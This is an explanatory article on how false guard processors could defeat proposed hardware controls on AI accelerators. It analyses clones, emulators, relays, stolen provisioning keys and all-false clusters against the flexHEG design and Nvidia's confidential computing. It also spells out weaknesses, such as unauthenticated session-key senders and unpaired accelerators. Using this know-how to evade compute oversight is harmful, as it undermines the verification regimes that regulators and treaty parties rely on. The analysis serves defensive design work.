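# Counterfeit, cloned and emulated guard processors for AI accelerators

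## What a guard processor does and how a false one could take its place

An AI accelerator is a chip, such as a graphics processing unit (GPU), that does the computation for training and running AI models. Some proposals for governing AI would add a separate security processor, called a guard processor, to the accelerator's data links. The guard enforces a policy on what the accelerator may do, and the links carry data only under secret keys that the guard supplies. An owner who wants to escape the policy could try to replace the guard with a device that supplies the keys without enforcing the policy. Whether this would work depends on how well the accelerator can distinguish the real guard from a substitute and how well the guard's maker protects certain secrets.

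No guard processor of this kind appears to be in wide use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts 20 proposed hardware mechanisms by readiness. On-chip metering of computation, the group that includes a guard in a sealed enclosure, is classed as "requires R&D", meaning technically plausible but without working prototypes. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such chips, which would take four more years to become widespread. Evidence about false guards therefore has to come from the published designs and from older products, such as phones, video links and server processors, whose makers also needed one device to recognise another.

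### Why the links matter

An accelerator gets its work from a host, the ordinary server processor beside it, which loads programs and data onto it and collects the results over a link, commonly PCI Express (PCIe). Faster links, such as Nvidia's NVLink, join accelerators to one another. The largest models do not fit in one chip's memory, so developers spread them over many accelerators, which exchange intermediate results throughout the work. An accelerator receives no work without the host link. If it loses only its links to other accelerators, it can still run small jobs but cannot take part in a large training run. A control on the links can therefore limit nearly every use of the chip without changes to its arithmetic circuits.

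Encryption turns the links into such a control. A link key is a symmetric key, the same secret number at both ends, used to encrypt and authenticate the traffic on one link for one session. The sender attaches to each packet a short code computed from the packet and the key, and the receiver discards any packet whose code does not match. If the accelerator's link circuits reject all traffic without a valid code, a guard can stop a link by withholding its key. If a link instead ran unencrypted when no key arrived, the owner could use it without the guard and would not need a false one.

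The policy could take many forms. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) discusses limits on where a chip may operate, licences that expire and caps on the computation that goes into one model. The paper calls its guard a guarantee processor and proposes housing it with the accelerator in a secure enclosure that wipes the secret keys when it detects tampering.

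### How an accelerator checks a guard

Designers use public-key cryptography to establish a guard's identity, because a symmetric key cannot do so when the two devices must first come to share it. Each guard holds a secret key, which in a sound design never leaves the chip, and a matching public key that anyone may see. The guard uses the secret key to compute a signature over a message. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature is valid for that message, but nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature without the secret key. The secret key that identifies a particular device is called its device key.

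A public key doesn't identify the maker of the device that holds it, so the maker issues a certificate, a signed statement that the key belongs to a genuine guard of a given model. Makers typically keep a root key under close protection, use it to certify an intermediate key, and use the intermediate key to certify individual devices at the factory. These signatures form a certificate chain. An accelerator with the root public key in its read-only memory can check any guard whose chain leads back to that root.

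Suppose an accelerator powers up with a guard on its host link. The guard sends its certificate chain, and the accelerator verifies each signature in turn. So far it has established only that the maker certified a certain public key. Anybody can copy a certificate. The accelerator therefore generates a fresh random number *n* and sends it as a challenge, along with a one-off public value *a* for working out the link key. The guard replies with a one-off value *b* of its own, a digest *h* of the firmware it is running, and a signature over all four, joined end to end:

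σ = Sign(device key, *n* ‖ *a* ‖ *b* ‖ *h*)

The accelerator checks σ against the public key in the certificate. Because *n* is new every time, a recording of an earlier answer fails. The signature also covers *h*, which makes the reply an attestation (a device's signed statement about its identity and the firmware it runs). The accelerator can compare *h* with a list of approved versions. The two sides use *a* and *b* for key agreement. Each combines the other's public value with its own secret value to compute the same link key, which an eavesdropper who saw both public values cannot compute. In mutual attestation, the accelerator also proves its identity to the guard before they agree on a key.

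The circuitry for such checks can be small. Ansari describes a related proposal in which thousands of small security blocks on the accelerator each verify signed licences, using public keys in read-only memory and random numbers from their own generators. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, and 10,000 blocks would add less than 1% to the area of an Nvidia H100, which has 80 billion transistors. The harder problem is that the check tests only whether the guard has a certified secret key at the moment of the challenge, not whether the guard enforces anything. A false guard with a certified key would send the accelerator much the same messages as a genuine guard with a very lenient policy.

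### Five kinds of substitute

The accelerator's conclusion is sound only if the device key has stayed inside one chip, the maker has certified only genuine guards, the checking circuits are intact, and the answer came from the device on the link. Each kind of false guard fails at least one of these conditions.

A counterfeit is a device that someone other than the authorised maker built and passes off as genuine. The simplest kind must look right and follow the link protocol, but it has no valid key, so it cannot sign the challenge and the exchange above exposes it at once. Its builder can succeed only by interfering with the checker, for instance by altering the check where the accelerator runs it in software that someone with physical access can change.

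A clone holds a copy of one genuine guard's device key and so has the same identity. An attacker must extract the key from a finished chip or copy it at the factory before the chip ships. The clone's certificate chain and signatures are then valid, so an accelerator on its own cannot cryptographically tell the clone from the original. A central service that logged identities could detect clones by finding the same guard in two data centres, or several hundred copies of it in one. Pairing, which binds an accelerator to one particular guard, also makes cloning harder. If every accelerator has its own guard, an owner of 10,000 accelerators would need 10,000 extracted keys instead of one.

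An emulator is software, or a programmable chip, that performs the guard's side of the protocol with stolen credentials. It does not have to resemble a guard physically. Its attestations are worthless because its author can fill in the digest of the approved firmware whatever code is running. If the stolen credential is a batch key, a secret attestation key that the maker installed in many devices, its appearance in many places looks normal. A maker who learns of the theft can revoke the key by telling checkers to stop accepting it, but revoking a batch key also cuts off every honest owner whose guard came from that batch. Inspectors would see that the guard was missing, but only if they were able to open the server.

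Someone who steals a provisioning key, the secret that the maker uses at manufacture to create or certify device keys, can build false guards with newly forged identities. So can someone with help from an employee who will run the certifying equipment for extra devices. Each false guard then has a unique key and a proper certificate, so a search for duplicates will not find it. A register of all the guards that the maker actually built would expose the false ones, provided that the accelerator or an inspector can consult it and the forger cannot add entries. Without a usable register, the maker has to revoke the intermediate certificate, and the genuine guards certified under it are no longer trusted until they receive new certificates.

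A relay needs no stolen secret, because it passes the accelerator's challenge to a genuine guard elsewhere and returns the answer. If the guard signed only *n*, the relay could forward this proof of identity and then agree on a link key itself. A signature that also covers *a* and *b* prevents this, because the relay cannot work out the key even though it sees both values. An owner might still benefit from a relay if the guard supplies keys but does not carry the traffic, because a genuine guard in another rack might release keys for an accelerator whose data never passes through it.

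Timing the reply gives only limited protection against relays. A signal travels roughly 20 centimetres through cable in a nanosecond, so a guard ten metres away adds about 100 nanoseconds to the round trip. A small security processor takes far longer than that to compute a signature, and the time can vary from one signature to the next. Timing could therefore reveal a guard on another continent, but it is unlikely to reveal one across the room unless the designers add a separate exchange with very quick and regular replies. A secure enclosure around both chips addresses the problem more directly, because an attacker has to insert the relay between them.

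### The owner as adversary

Many authenticity checks on equipment protect the buyer. A company that pays for a genuine network switch wants the check to work, and if a device fails it, the company complains to the seller and perhaps to the police. The owner of a guarded accelerator may instead want a false guard to pass. The owner has physical possession of the hardware, can buy spare guards, and can spend months working on them in a laboratory, destroying dozens to obtain one key. If a false guard passes the check, nobody on the site has a reason to report it.

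The owner's possession of the accelerator also weakens checks that need outside information. The accelerator connects to the outside world only through equipment that the owner controls, so the owner can withhold a revocation list or an updated register. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the guarantee processor could be required to install a firmware update at regular intervals, such as every three months, and to block the chip otherwise. This would keep genuine guards current, but a false guard would lack the rule. To catch false guards, the accelerator itself would have to enforce a deadline by refusing old certificates, which requires a clock that the owner cannot set back.

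Researchers disagree about how much resistance a design should offer to such an owner. Petrie and colleagues ask for enclosures that can resist "even highly-motivated nation states" and a supply chain that all parties can monitor to their own satisfaction. Ansari distinguishes commercial firms, well-resourced non-state groups and nation states, and regards absolute tamper-proofing as the wrong standard. Ansari instead proposes tamper evidence, on the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors look for signs of interference with nuclear material and equipment. This standard is easier to meet, but it assumes that inspectors visit and that the equipment they examine is genuine. Ansari also notes that a single enclosed guard is easier to harden than circuits spread across a chip, but is a single point of failure, and substitution attacks that point.

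### Counterfeit switches and dummy servers

Counterfeit Cisco switches have run genuine Cisco software by bypassing its authenticity check. In autumn 2019 an IT company found that some of its network switches had failed after a software upgrade, and learned while negotiating replacements that they were suspected fakes. *The Fake Cisco* (Janushkevich, 2020), written for the security firm F-Secure, analyses two of them, both imitations of the Catalyst 2960-X series. Extra hardware altered the software in memory at every start so that the authenticity check did not stop the switch from working. Janushkevich describes no theft of a Cisco signing key. The counterfeiters, who had physical access to the boards, exploited a previously undocumented flaw in a security component, and the genuine switch had the same flaw.

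One fake used a cheap, improvised add-on circuit. The other had a redesigned circuit board with the bypass built in, which Janushkevich took as a sign of considerable investment and possibly of access to Cisco's design files. He concluded with reasonable confidence that neither contained a backdoor, so the effort apparently went only into making the switches pass as genuine and sell. Cisco's brand-protection organisation works with customs authorities, and together they seized counterfeit goods worth $626,880 on one day in April 2019. Cisco's software also displayed a warning on the upgraded switch that Cisco might not have made the device.

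F-Secure reported in *Hunting for backdoors in counterfeit Cisco devices* (2020) that forged hardware commonly fails after a software update. Detection in this case depended on an honest buyer, who installed the maker's upgrade and called in investigators when the switches stopped working. An owner who had fitted false guards on purpose would decline the upgrade, or try it on one machine first. The case is also relevant to where the accelerator should do its checking, because a valid signature on the software was of little use once somebody could change the software between the check and its execution.

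The export trade in AI hardware already shows the motive. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three men with conspiring to divert servers containing restricted AI chips to China. According to *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers from a US manufacturer in 2024 and 2025 at the defendants' direction. Servers worth at least $510 million allegedly went on to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

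When the manufacturer audited the company's stock in August 2025, prosecutors allege, the defendants set out thousands of "dummy" servers, non-working physical replicas, in place of the real ones. Some of the dummies were allegedly used again for an inspection by the US Department of Commerce, after one defendant and a broker used a hair dryer to remove and attach labels and serial-number stickers. In *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the U.S. Department of Justice quotes its head of national security on "staged dummy servers to mislead inspectors".

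These remain allegations, except where a defendant has admitted them. *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, in the Indian Express, reported that Ting-Wei Sun, the defendant whom prosecutors place in the warehouse, pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls. Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the manufacturer, pleaded not guilty, and his trial is set for 2 November 2026, according to *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* in Tom's Hardware. The third man is a fugitive. The manufacturer, widely believed to be Super Micro Computer, is not a defendant. In a separate case, the Justice Department announced in *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* that it had seized more than $50 million in Nvidia technology and cash, and that a Houston company and its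 owner had pleaded guilty.

Nobody in the warehouse had to defeat any cryptography, because a sticker can be attached to any box. If the inspectors had been able to challenge a guard processor in each server, a replica that does not switch on would have failed. A replica containing a small computer that relayed the challenge to the real server abroad might have passed, at least if the inspectors did not time the reply, and such a device would cost little compared with the shipment. The owner could also leave the genuine guard processors behind in working order to answer the inspectors' challenges, and run the accelerators elsewhere with false ones. Challenging the guard processor would not detect this. To prevent it, the accelerator itself has to reject a false guard processor, or the enclosure has to make the two chips inseparable.

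## How guard processors exchange keys in the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee design

James Petrie, Onni Aarne, Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple have described one guard design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), in enough detail to work out what a false guard could do. An interim report, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024), set out a first version. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British public research funder, commissioned the three-part series that followed in April 2025. Part I is an overview by Petrie and colleagues. Part II, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), explains how the guards exchange keys. Part III, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), covers treaties, factory oversight and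 inspections.

### The guard on the data path

Each flexHEG enclosure holds one or more accelerators, their memory and a guard. Petrie and Aarne want the guard to be small and open source, so that states that distrust each other can study the design and compare it with sample chips. Ideally, the guard would have about 1/192 of the computing power of an Nvidia Blackwell accelerator, enough to repeat and check the work of one of the chip's 192 main processing units.

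Petrie and Aarne prefer an "interlock", a component on the data path through which all data and instructions must pass to reach the accelerator. If the guard only watched the accelerator from a spare slot on the circuit board, the owner might feed it false readings. The guard encrypts whatever leaves the enclosure and decrypts whatever comes in. The accelerator handles only unencrypted data and needs no new cryptographic circuits, so the same guard could work with chips from several makers, who would have to disclose less about their designs.

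Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting an H100's NVLink traffic, at 900 gigabytes per second, would take the equivalent of about 3% of the chip's computing power, and encrypting its PCIe traffic about 0.5%. Network cards, which connect servers to one another, already contain encryption circuits, although they run at no more than about 100 gigabytes per second. Petrie and Aarne still regard the network card as the most promising place for a guard, because an outside company could build one without redesigning the accelerator.

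The guard's enclosure can be tamper-evident, so that inspectors can see if someone has opened it, or tamper-responsive. A tamper-responsive enclosure detects an attempt to open it, for instance through a conductive mesh in its walls, and then erases keys or destroys the accelerator with a surge from charged capacitors. IBM and Private Machines sell four devices with the highest physical rating under FIPS 140, the US standard for cryptographic hardware. Petrie and Aarne know of no public break of any of them, but they think a nation state could probably defeat the best current enclosures. The certified devices also produce far less heat than an accelerator, which can give off 1,200 watts.

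### Seven steps to an encrypted cluster

Training a large model requires many enclosures to exchange data over cables that the owner can reach. Petrie and Aarne propose a protocol called encrypted cluster formation, which gives each guard the keys it needs for this traffic:

1. A network graph, declared in advance, gives every device a unique identifier and shows which devices may send data to which.
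2. Each guard reads the graph and lists the devices to which it must send data.
3. Each guard looks up the public keys of those devices, either by asking an outside governance system or by consulting a table that it stores locally.
4. Each guard generates a random session key and loads it into the encryption circuit on its outgoing path. This one key serves as the link key for everything the guard sends.
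5. The guard encrypts a copy of its session key with the public key of each approved recipient and sends out the copies.
6. Each recipient decrypts the session keys that reach it. It may also check that it has approval to communicate with the senders.
7. The recipient loads the approved keys into the decryption circuit on its incoming path.

A false guard with no stolen credentials cannot read what a genuine guard sends. Suppose guard A is genuine and should send data to guard B, but the owner has installed a false guard, F. A will not encrypt a session key with F's own public key, because that key is not in the table. If F presents B's identifier instead, it receives a session key that only B's secret key can decrypt.

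The protocol gives less protection against a false sender. Anyone who knows B's public key can encrypt a session key for B, and the seven steps include no signature to show who did. The approval check in step 6 is optional. As written, the protocol would let F invent a session key and send it to B in A's name. Petrie and Aarne list authenticated communication among their design goals, so a finished system would presumably require the sender to sign the message in step 5. The omission matters because the recipients of a guard's data also rely on its reports.

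One such report is a running count of floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic arithmetic steps of AI training. Each guard logs the number of operations performed by every accelerator that may have influenced its data, and sends the log with the data. The receiving guard adds any new accelerators to its own log and keeps the higher figure for those already listed. Policies that cap the computation used for one model depend on this log. If the other guards accepted F as genuine, F could report a low figure for its own accelerator, and the finished model would appear to have used less computation than it did.

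Petrie and Aarne give each sender a single session key, instead of one for every pair of devices, because AI workloads often send the same data to many recipients. They concede that an attacker who compromises one device can use every session key it holds to read or forge traffic from those senders. In a cluster of 1,000 devices that all communicate with one another, one compromised device would hold the session keys of the other 999. With a separate key for each pair, the attacker would obtain the keys to 999 of the 499,500 connections.

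To limit forgery, they suggest that each guard occasionally use its device key to sign a digest of what it has sent. Recipients would discover forged data at the next signature, but might already have used it. The signatures would not stop the attacker from reading traffic.

Guards that lack the capacity to encrypt everything could use a less demanding scheme, in which the sender attaches real authentication codes to only some blocks of data and the recipient checks a smaller random selection. If recipients checked one block in 100, an attacker who altered 100 blocks would have about a 37% chance of going undetected. The data would also travel unencrypted, so anyone who tapped the cable could read it.

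### Finding the right public key

The two ways of looking up keys in step 3 catch different kinds of false guard. With the governance system, every guard requests approval before it sends anything, and the reply contains an approval certificate and the recipients' public keys. The approval may limit the connection's bandwidth or duration. A service that receives all these requests could also detect clones, but operators would have to let an outside body know how their clusters are arranged.

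A local table avoids that disclosure and works without an outside connection. The accelerator's manufacturer would typically supply it, as Nvidia already does for customers who verify its devices offline. Rival states might not trust a manufacturer's table, so Petrie and Aarne propose that each party monitoring the factory publish its own. Third parties could then compare the tables.

Suppose three states watch a factory make 100,000 guards, and a thief uses a stolen provisioning key to create identities for 500 fake ones. The fake guards' public keys appear in none of the states' tables, so genuine guards will not send them session keys, even though their certificates are valid. If one state secretly adds the 500 keys to its table, comparing the tables reveals entries that the other two never recorded. The thief would need help from all three states, or a way to change the table inside the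 genuine guards.

Published tables would not expose a clone, because it uses the public key of the guard it copies, which is in all of them. Petrie and Aarne also don't specify what a guard should do with a key that appears in only two of three tables. Rejecting the key would let any one state exclude legitimate devices by leaving them out, while accepting it would let two states collude to admit false ones. For firmware updates, they propose a voting rule under which a guard installs an update only if enough of a fixed list of parties have signed it. A similar rule could apply to the tables.

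### Which device checks the guard

In the interlock design, only other guards check whether a guard is genuine. The accelerator accepts any data that arrives on its pins, and the enclosure is supposed to ensure that the data comes from the guard beside it. An owner who removes the accelerator from the enclosure without breaking it can connect it to anything.

In a link-key design, the accelerator encrypts its own links and the guard supplies the keys. Petrie and Aarne touch on this arrangement twice. One of their specifications would allow the guard to control separate encryption hardware instead of encrypting the data itself. They also consider letting programs on the accelerator do the encryption, but add that "safe transport of keys would need to be solved". Safe transport includes establishing where the keys came from. If the accelerator's link circuits accepted a key from any device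 in the guard's position, a random-number generator could replace the guard. The accelerator therefore has to check the guard's identity, which requires circuits that the interlock design leaves out. (Nvidia's current accelerators prove their own identity to the host, which is the opposite direction.)

The table applies to an owner who has obtained working accelerators outside their enclosures. In the link-key column, each accelerator verifies its guard's signature and runs its links only if they are encrypted.

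| Situation | Interlock design | Link-key design |
|---|---|---|
| One false guard without a valid device key, among genuine guards | Its accelerator runs, but cannot read data from the genuine guards | Its accelerator rejects the keys |
| One clone, among genuine guards | The other guards accept it | Its accelerator accepts it, unless paired with a different guard |
| All guards false, no valid device key | The whole cluster runs | Every accelerator rejects the keys |
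| All guards false, one device key copied into each | The whole cluster runs, without needing the copied key | The whole cluster runs, unless each accelerator is paired with its own guard |

### A cluster made wholly of false guards

With an interlock, the owner of a cluster in which every guard is false can program the guards to share any keys or to leave the traffic unencrypted. Because no genuine guard takes part, the false guards need neither approval from the governance system nor an entry in a published table. Encrypted cluster formation keeps false guards from accessing genuine guards' data, but the owner of such a cluster does not need that data.

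The owner of a retrofitted accelerator may not need to build a false guard. If the guard is a special network card, the owner can replace it with an ordinary one, because existing accelerators already work with ordinary cards. The owner would lose access to any model that genuine guards had encrypted for one another, and could not produce a valid certificate of how a new model was trained. Those losses would matter to a company that needed the certificate to sell its product, but much less to a government training a model in secret.

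The remaining obstacle is getting working accelerators out of their enclosures. An owner who wants 10,000 accelerators must open 10,000 enclosures if each holds one, but only 139 if each holds a rack of 72. Petrie and Aarne expect larger enclosures to be quicker to design and deploy, but acknowledge that a single breach would release more accelerators.

If the enclosure only erases the guard's keys when it detects a breach, the owner can't impersonate that guard, but the accelerator can still run because it never needed those keys. To prevent the owner from building a cluster in which every interlock is fake, the enclosure also has to disable the accelerator.

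Petrie and Aarne consider a gentler method based on a physically unclonable function, a circuit that derives a secret key from tiny variations in its own material. If the walls of the enclosure formed part of this circuit, opening the enclosure would destroy the key. The key could encrypt firmware that the accelerator needs to run. However, they point out that an attacker who obtained the firmware once could unlock every device, and that one dishonest employee of the manufacturer could leak it.

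In a link-key design, an owner who has opened the enclosure must still supply a signature to each accelerator. If accelerators are not paired with particular guards, the owner could copy one device key into thousands of false guards, and every accelerator would accept them. The accelerators could make this harder by sharing the identity of the guard that supplied their keys. A genuine guard may manage several accelerators in one enclosure, but an accelerator could stop operating if it found the same guard identity on hundreds of its peers. The flexHEG reports do not propose such a check.

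### Accelerators that never receive a guard

An owner might also obtain accelerators before they are enclosed. In the interim report, Petrie and colleagues favoured a separate guard chip because outsiders could audit it more easily than a circuit inside a proprietary accelerator. They acknowledged a "major potential downside", which is that someone who intercepted the supply chain could obtain unrestricted accelerators. In a footnote, they made an exception for an accelerator that is "cryptographically paired so that it cannot operate without a particular secure processor".

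Pairing would close the gap only if the accelerator could not run until it was paired. Otherwise, an unpaired chip would be as useful to a thief as an ordinary one. The factory would also have to authorise each pairing, because a chip that paired with the first device connected to it would accept a thief's fake guard processor. The key used to authorise pairings would then be another secret to protect.

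Building the guard into the accelerator's silicon would make diversion harder, because the factory would print both circuits together. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding such circuits to all the leading designs would take one to four years, and that the new chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace older ones in frontier AI development. Retrofitting could be quicker, but they concede that it may need extra supply-chain security and that an attacker may find it easier to separate a retrofitted guard from its accelerator.

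Aarne and Petrie propose close oversight of the factories that make the guards. Independent laboratories would test every guard, and inspectors would examine about one finished device in 1,000 much more thoroughly, imaging some of the chips in detail. If an attacker slipped 1,000 altered devices into production, the chance that at least one would be sampled is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. This oversight would help against sabotage on the official production line, but it would not reveal false guards made elsewhere, because the inspectors would sample only devices from that line.

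Inspectors need to know where the accelerators are. Aarne and Petrie propose a registry of devices and their owners, with random visits to check that each owner still has the device and nobody has tampered with it. Failed devices would go to a trusted facility for destruction. This matters because hardware failures are common enough that an owner could remove a working chip and plausibly claim it had failed. During 54 days of training its Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100 accelerators, Meta recorded 466 interruptions and attributed 78% of the unexpected ones to confirmed hardware problems.

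### When detection is enough

Neither the limitations in Part I nor the lists of attacks in Parts II and III include a device that poses as a guard. The closest entry in Part II is an attack on the systems that authorise flexHEG devices, such as the theft of authorisation keys. Part III mentions a compromised factory whose products could falsify verification. The closest passage in Part I concerns military systems such as drones. Petrie and colleagues call it "a very difficult problem" to ensure that nobody can swap out the flexHEG chip during a conflict. The same problem arises in a data centre, where the owner has more time and better tools.

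The consequences of a stolen authorisation key depend on what the key authorises. A thief with the keys that sign firmware updates could install a lenient policy on genuine guards and would not need fake ones. Requiring signatures from several parties reduces this risk, because the thief must steal several keys. If the stolen key certifies new devices, the published tables would be the main defence.

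Petrie and Aarne distinguish covert adversaries, who break the rules only if they expect to avoid detection, from overt adversaries, who are willing to break them openly. They treat companies under domestic regulation as covert. Such a company could involve only a few employees, because others might blow the whistle, and could tamper with only as many devices as it could plausibly report lost. A state that wants to appear to comply with a treaty is also covert, but might assign hundreds of specialists to the task. A state that has openly abandoned the treaty could use thousands, and could remove guards on an industrial scale.

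Detection can be enough against a covert adversary. If the owner of a declared data centre had fitted 500 of its 10,000 accelerators with false guards, an inspector who examined 50 at random would have about a 92% chance of selecting at least one altered accelerator. The inspector would still have to recognise the substitution, for instance from signs that someone had opened a tamper-evident enclosure. If the owner had altered only five accelerators, the chance of selecting one would be about 2.5%. Five accelerators would contribute little to a large training run, but Aarne and Petrie note that a thief may need to compromise only one device to extract a valuable model.

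Random inspection does not cover sites the owner has not declared. Aarne and Petrie expect intelligence agencies to look for such sites by checking satellite images for unexplained buildings and watching for changes in AI researchers' behaviour. A cluster at an undeclared site whose guard processors were all false would have to use accelerators that were missing from the registry or had been diverted from their registered locations.

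An overt adversary can turn inspectors away and does not care who sees a broken seal, so the seal has no deterrent value. In the interlock design, the enclosure would have to destroy each accelerator before the owner could remove it. In a link-key design with pairing, an accelerator that survived the opening of its enclosure would still reject a substitute guard, at least until the owner extracted the right device key or altered the accelerator's checking circuit.

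### Prototypes and criticism

The interim report mentions an effort to build a proof of concept from off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000 per unit, mostly for the AI processor. Petrie and colleagues did not intend this proof of concept to meet all their security requirements. By April 2025 there was also a flexHEG prototype that measured power consumption in detail. Such measurements can help identify what an accelerator is doing, but they do not test whether a guard can control the data path or exchange keys with other guards.

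Petrie and Aarne set out a programme costing $10 million to $100 million to develop a working version. They allow 2 to 10 person-years to adapt existing tamper-evident methods and 10 to 40 to design an open-source guard circuit. If the parts fitted easily into existing hardware, deployment could follow within two to four years. Otherwise it would have to wait for accelerator makers to build in the changes. The programme includes attacks by outside security testers, but does not specifically call for an attempt to substitute a fake guard processor.

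A year later, Ansari gave flexHEG's verification functions the same readiness rating as on-chip metering. He suggests using the performance counters in existing chips for domestic regulation in the near term, and enclosed guards later for international verification. He also says the published literature has not addressed how much passing all traffic through a guard would slow performance. Petrie and Aarne's percentages cover the overhead of encryption, but they are rough calculations and do not measure the delay a guard would add.

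Ansari considers physical attacks by nation states realistic but hard to scale, because even a highly capable state could not economically edit or probe thousands of chips one at a time. He considers a backdoor inserted during design or manufacture more serious, since it could affect a whole production run. His argument about scale holds if the owner has to open every enclosure or extract a separate key for every paired accelerator, but not for an unpaired link-key design, because one extracted device key would work for every false guard.

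## Nvidia's confidential computing and the question of which side proves its identity

Nvidia's recent data-centre GPUs contain much of the circuitry that a link-key design would need, because the company sells a feature called confidential computing. It is for customers who rent GPUs in someone else's data centre and don't want the operator to see their data. The customer's programs run on the host in a confidential virtual machine, whose memory an Intel or AMD processor encrypts so that the operator's software cannot read it. Before this machine sends any sensitive data, it must verify that the device at the other end of the PCIe link is a genuine Nvidia GPU with approved firmware.

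Nvidia has published little about how this works inside the GPU. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, 2026) reconstructed it for the H100 by intercepting messages between the driver (the host software that operates the GPU) and the chip, and comparing them with Nvidia's patents. They assume an attacker who controls the host, can alter PCIe traffic, and can reflash or unplug the GPU, but cannot open the chip's package. The owner of a guarded accelerator would have all these powers and could also try to open the package.

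### How the GPU proves its identity

Nvidia burns a unique device key into fuses in each GPU during manufacture, and only a security microcontroller inside the GPU can read it. The GPU signs its reports with a separate attestation key. It derives this key pair at startup from a fused secret and digests of the firmware it is loading, so different firmware produces a different key pair. The GPU then uses the device key to sign a certificate for the public attestation key.

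This attestation certificate is the lowest of five in the chain. The four above it are a certificate for the device key, one for the Nvidia authority that certifies devices, one for the GPU model, and Nvidia's root certificate. The GPU supplies the lowest two and the driver supplies the others. A compromised driver could supply a false root, so the verifier, the checking program in the customer's virtual machine, uses its own copy of the root instead. It also checks with an online Nvidia service whether any certificate has been revoked.

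The verifier then requests a report signed with the attestation key. The report contains 64 records, each with the digest of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration setting. It also identifies the driver and firmware versions. The verifier downloads the reference values for those versions from Nvidia, checks their signature, and compares them with the report. If everything matches, the customer can switch the GPU to its "ready" state.

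### Session keys and encrypted links

The driver and the GPU agree on keys under the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), a standard for authentication between hardware components. The driver is the requester, the side that opens the exchange, and a microcontroller in the GPU is the responder. They derive 44 keys from a shared master secret. Of these, 32 protect bulk data transfers, and the rest protect commands, error reports and other control traffic. Most of the keys work in only one direction. For bulk transfers, a counter that advances with every message prevents an attacker from successfully resending old encrypted data.

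The keys protect only individual transfers on the link. Gu and colleagues found that the driver encrypts the content of its commands but leaves the queue headers readable in shared memory. An attacker on the host could alter those headers to reorder, repeat or drop commands. If a guard enforced its policy by sending the accelerator an order to stop, the owner could drop that order. A guard that instead withholds a link key avoids this problem, because the owner gains nothing by dropping the message that contains the key.

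PCIe has its own encryption standard, Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE), which encrypts the packets themselves in hardware. Gu and colleagues report that Nvidia's driver, as of version 590, did not yet use it on either Hopper (the H100's generation) or its successor, Blackwell. Linux gained initial support for PCIe link encryption and device authentication in February 2026.

Nvidia left NVLink traffic unencrypted on Hopper to preserve speed. Blackwell encrypts it, and *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measured the slowdown on a server with eight B200 GPUs. With well-chosen settings, a large language model answered requests about 1.5% more slowly on four GPUs and about 3% more slowly on eight. Training slowed by 10% to 13%, entirely because of encrypted traffic between GPUs. Poorly configured software lost 30% to 40% of its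 performance.

PCIe transfers ran at about 10 gigabytes per second per GPU, because the current software encrypts each GPU's traffic on a single processor core. Submitting one piece of work took 15.7 microseconds instead of 3.45. Encryption alone would therefore not make a guard impractical, although these tests did not include the delay that a separate processor on the data path would add.

Gu and colleagues expect encrypted NVLink to require a separate key for each pair of GPUs, which would mean 28 keys in a server with eight GPUs and 2,556 in a rack of 72. In a link-key design, the guard would have to supply these keys as well as the one for the host link.

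### What the GPU checks about its partner

All the checks described so far run in the customer's virtual machine and concern the GPU. Gu and colleagues don't describe any step in which the GPU checks the driver's identity. The driver's kernel modules are open source, so a secret key built into them would prove little, because anyone could copy it.

Asad and Grunseid write that the GPU releases its session keys "only after the attestation chain validates". That chain proves the identity of the GPU and the virtual machine to a remote customer, so the statement does not show that the GPU decides whether to trust its partner. Their paper measures speed and explicitly does not audit security. Gu and colleagues, who traced the start-up sequence, describe the key negotiation as part of the GPU's initialisation and leave the final decision to the user, who is the adversary in a guard design.

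This direction of trust suits the product because only the customer, who has confidential data to protect, stands to lose from dealing with an impostor. *Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, follows the same pattern. In its prototype, a service acting for the model's owner decides which computers receive the key to an encrypted AI model, and only those that can attest to their hardware qualify.

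Confidential computing is also optional. An administrator can switch it off and restart the GPU, which then works normally over unencrypted links. Asad and Grunseid used this option to compare speeds with and without the feature. An owner could therefore avoid a guard built on the present feature by switching the feature off, without needing a fake guard.

An earlier accelerator came closer to a guard design. *Confidential Computing within an AI Accelerator* (Vaswani, Volos and colleagues, 2023) describes experimental security extensions that Graphcore and Microsoft added to the GC200, an AI chip manufactured in 2020. A separate microcontroller on the circuit board holds the device's secret and loads keys into encryption circuits on the accelerator's PCIe path. The extensions took up less than 1% of the chip and slowed training by less than 5%.

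The GC200's microcontroller also partly checks the parties to a training job. Each party submits a key-exchange value, a signature over that value and a certificate. The microcontroller verifies the signatures, which establishes that each party holds the key named in its certificate. It includes digests of the certificates in its own signed report, along with its own fresh key-exchange value. The parties then decide whether to accept one another before they release their data keys, whereas a guarded accelerator would have to decide for itself which parties to accept.

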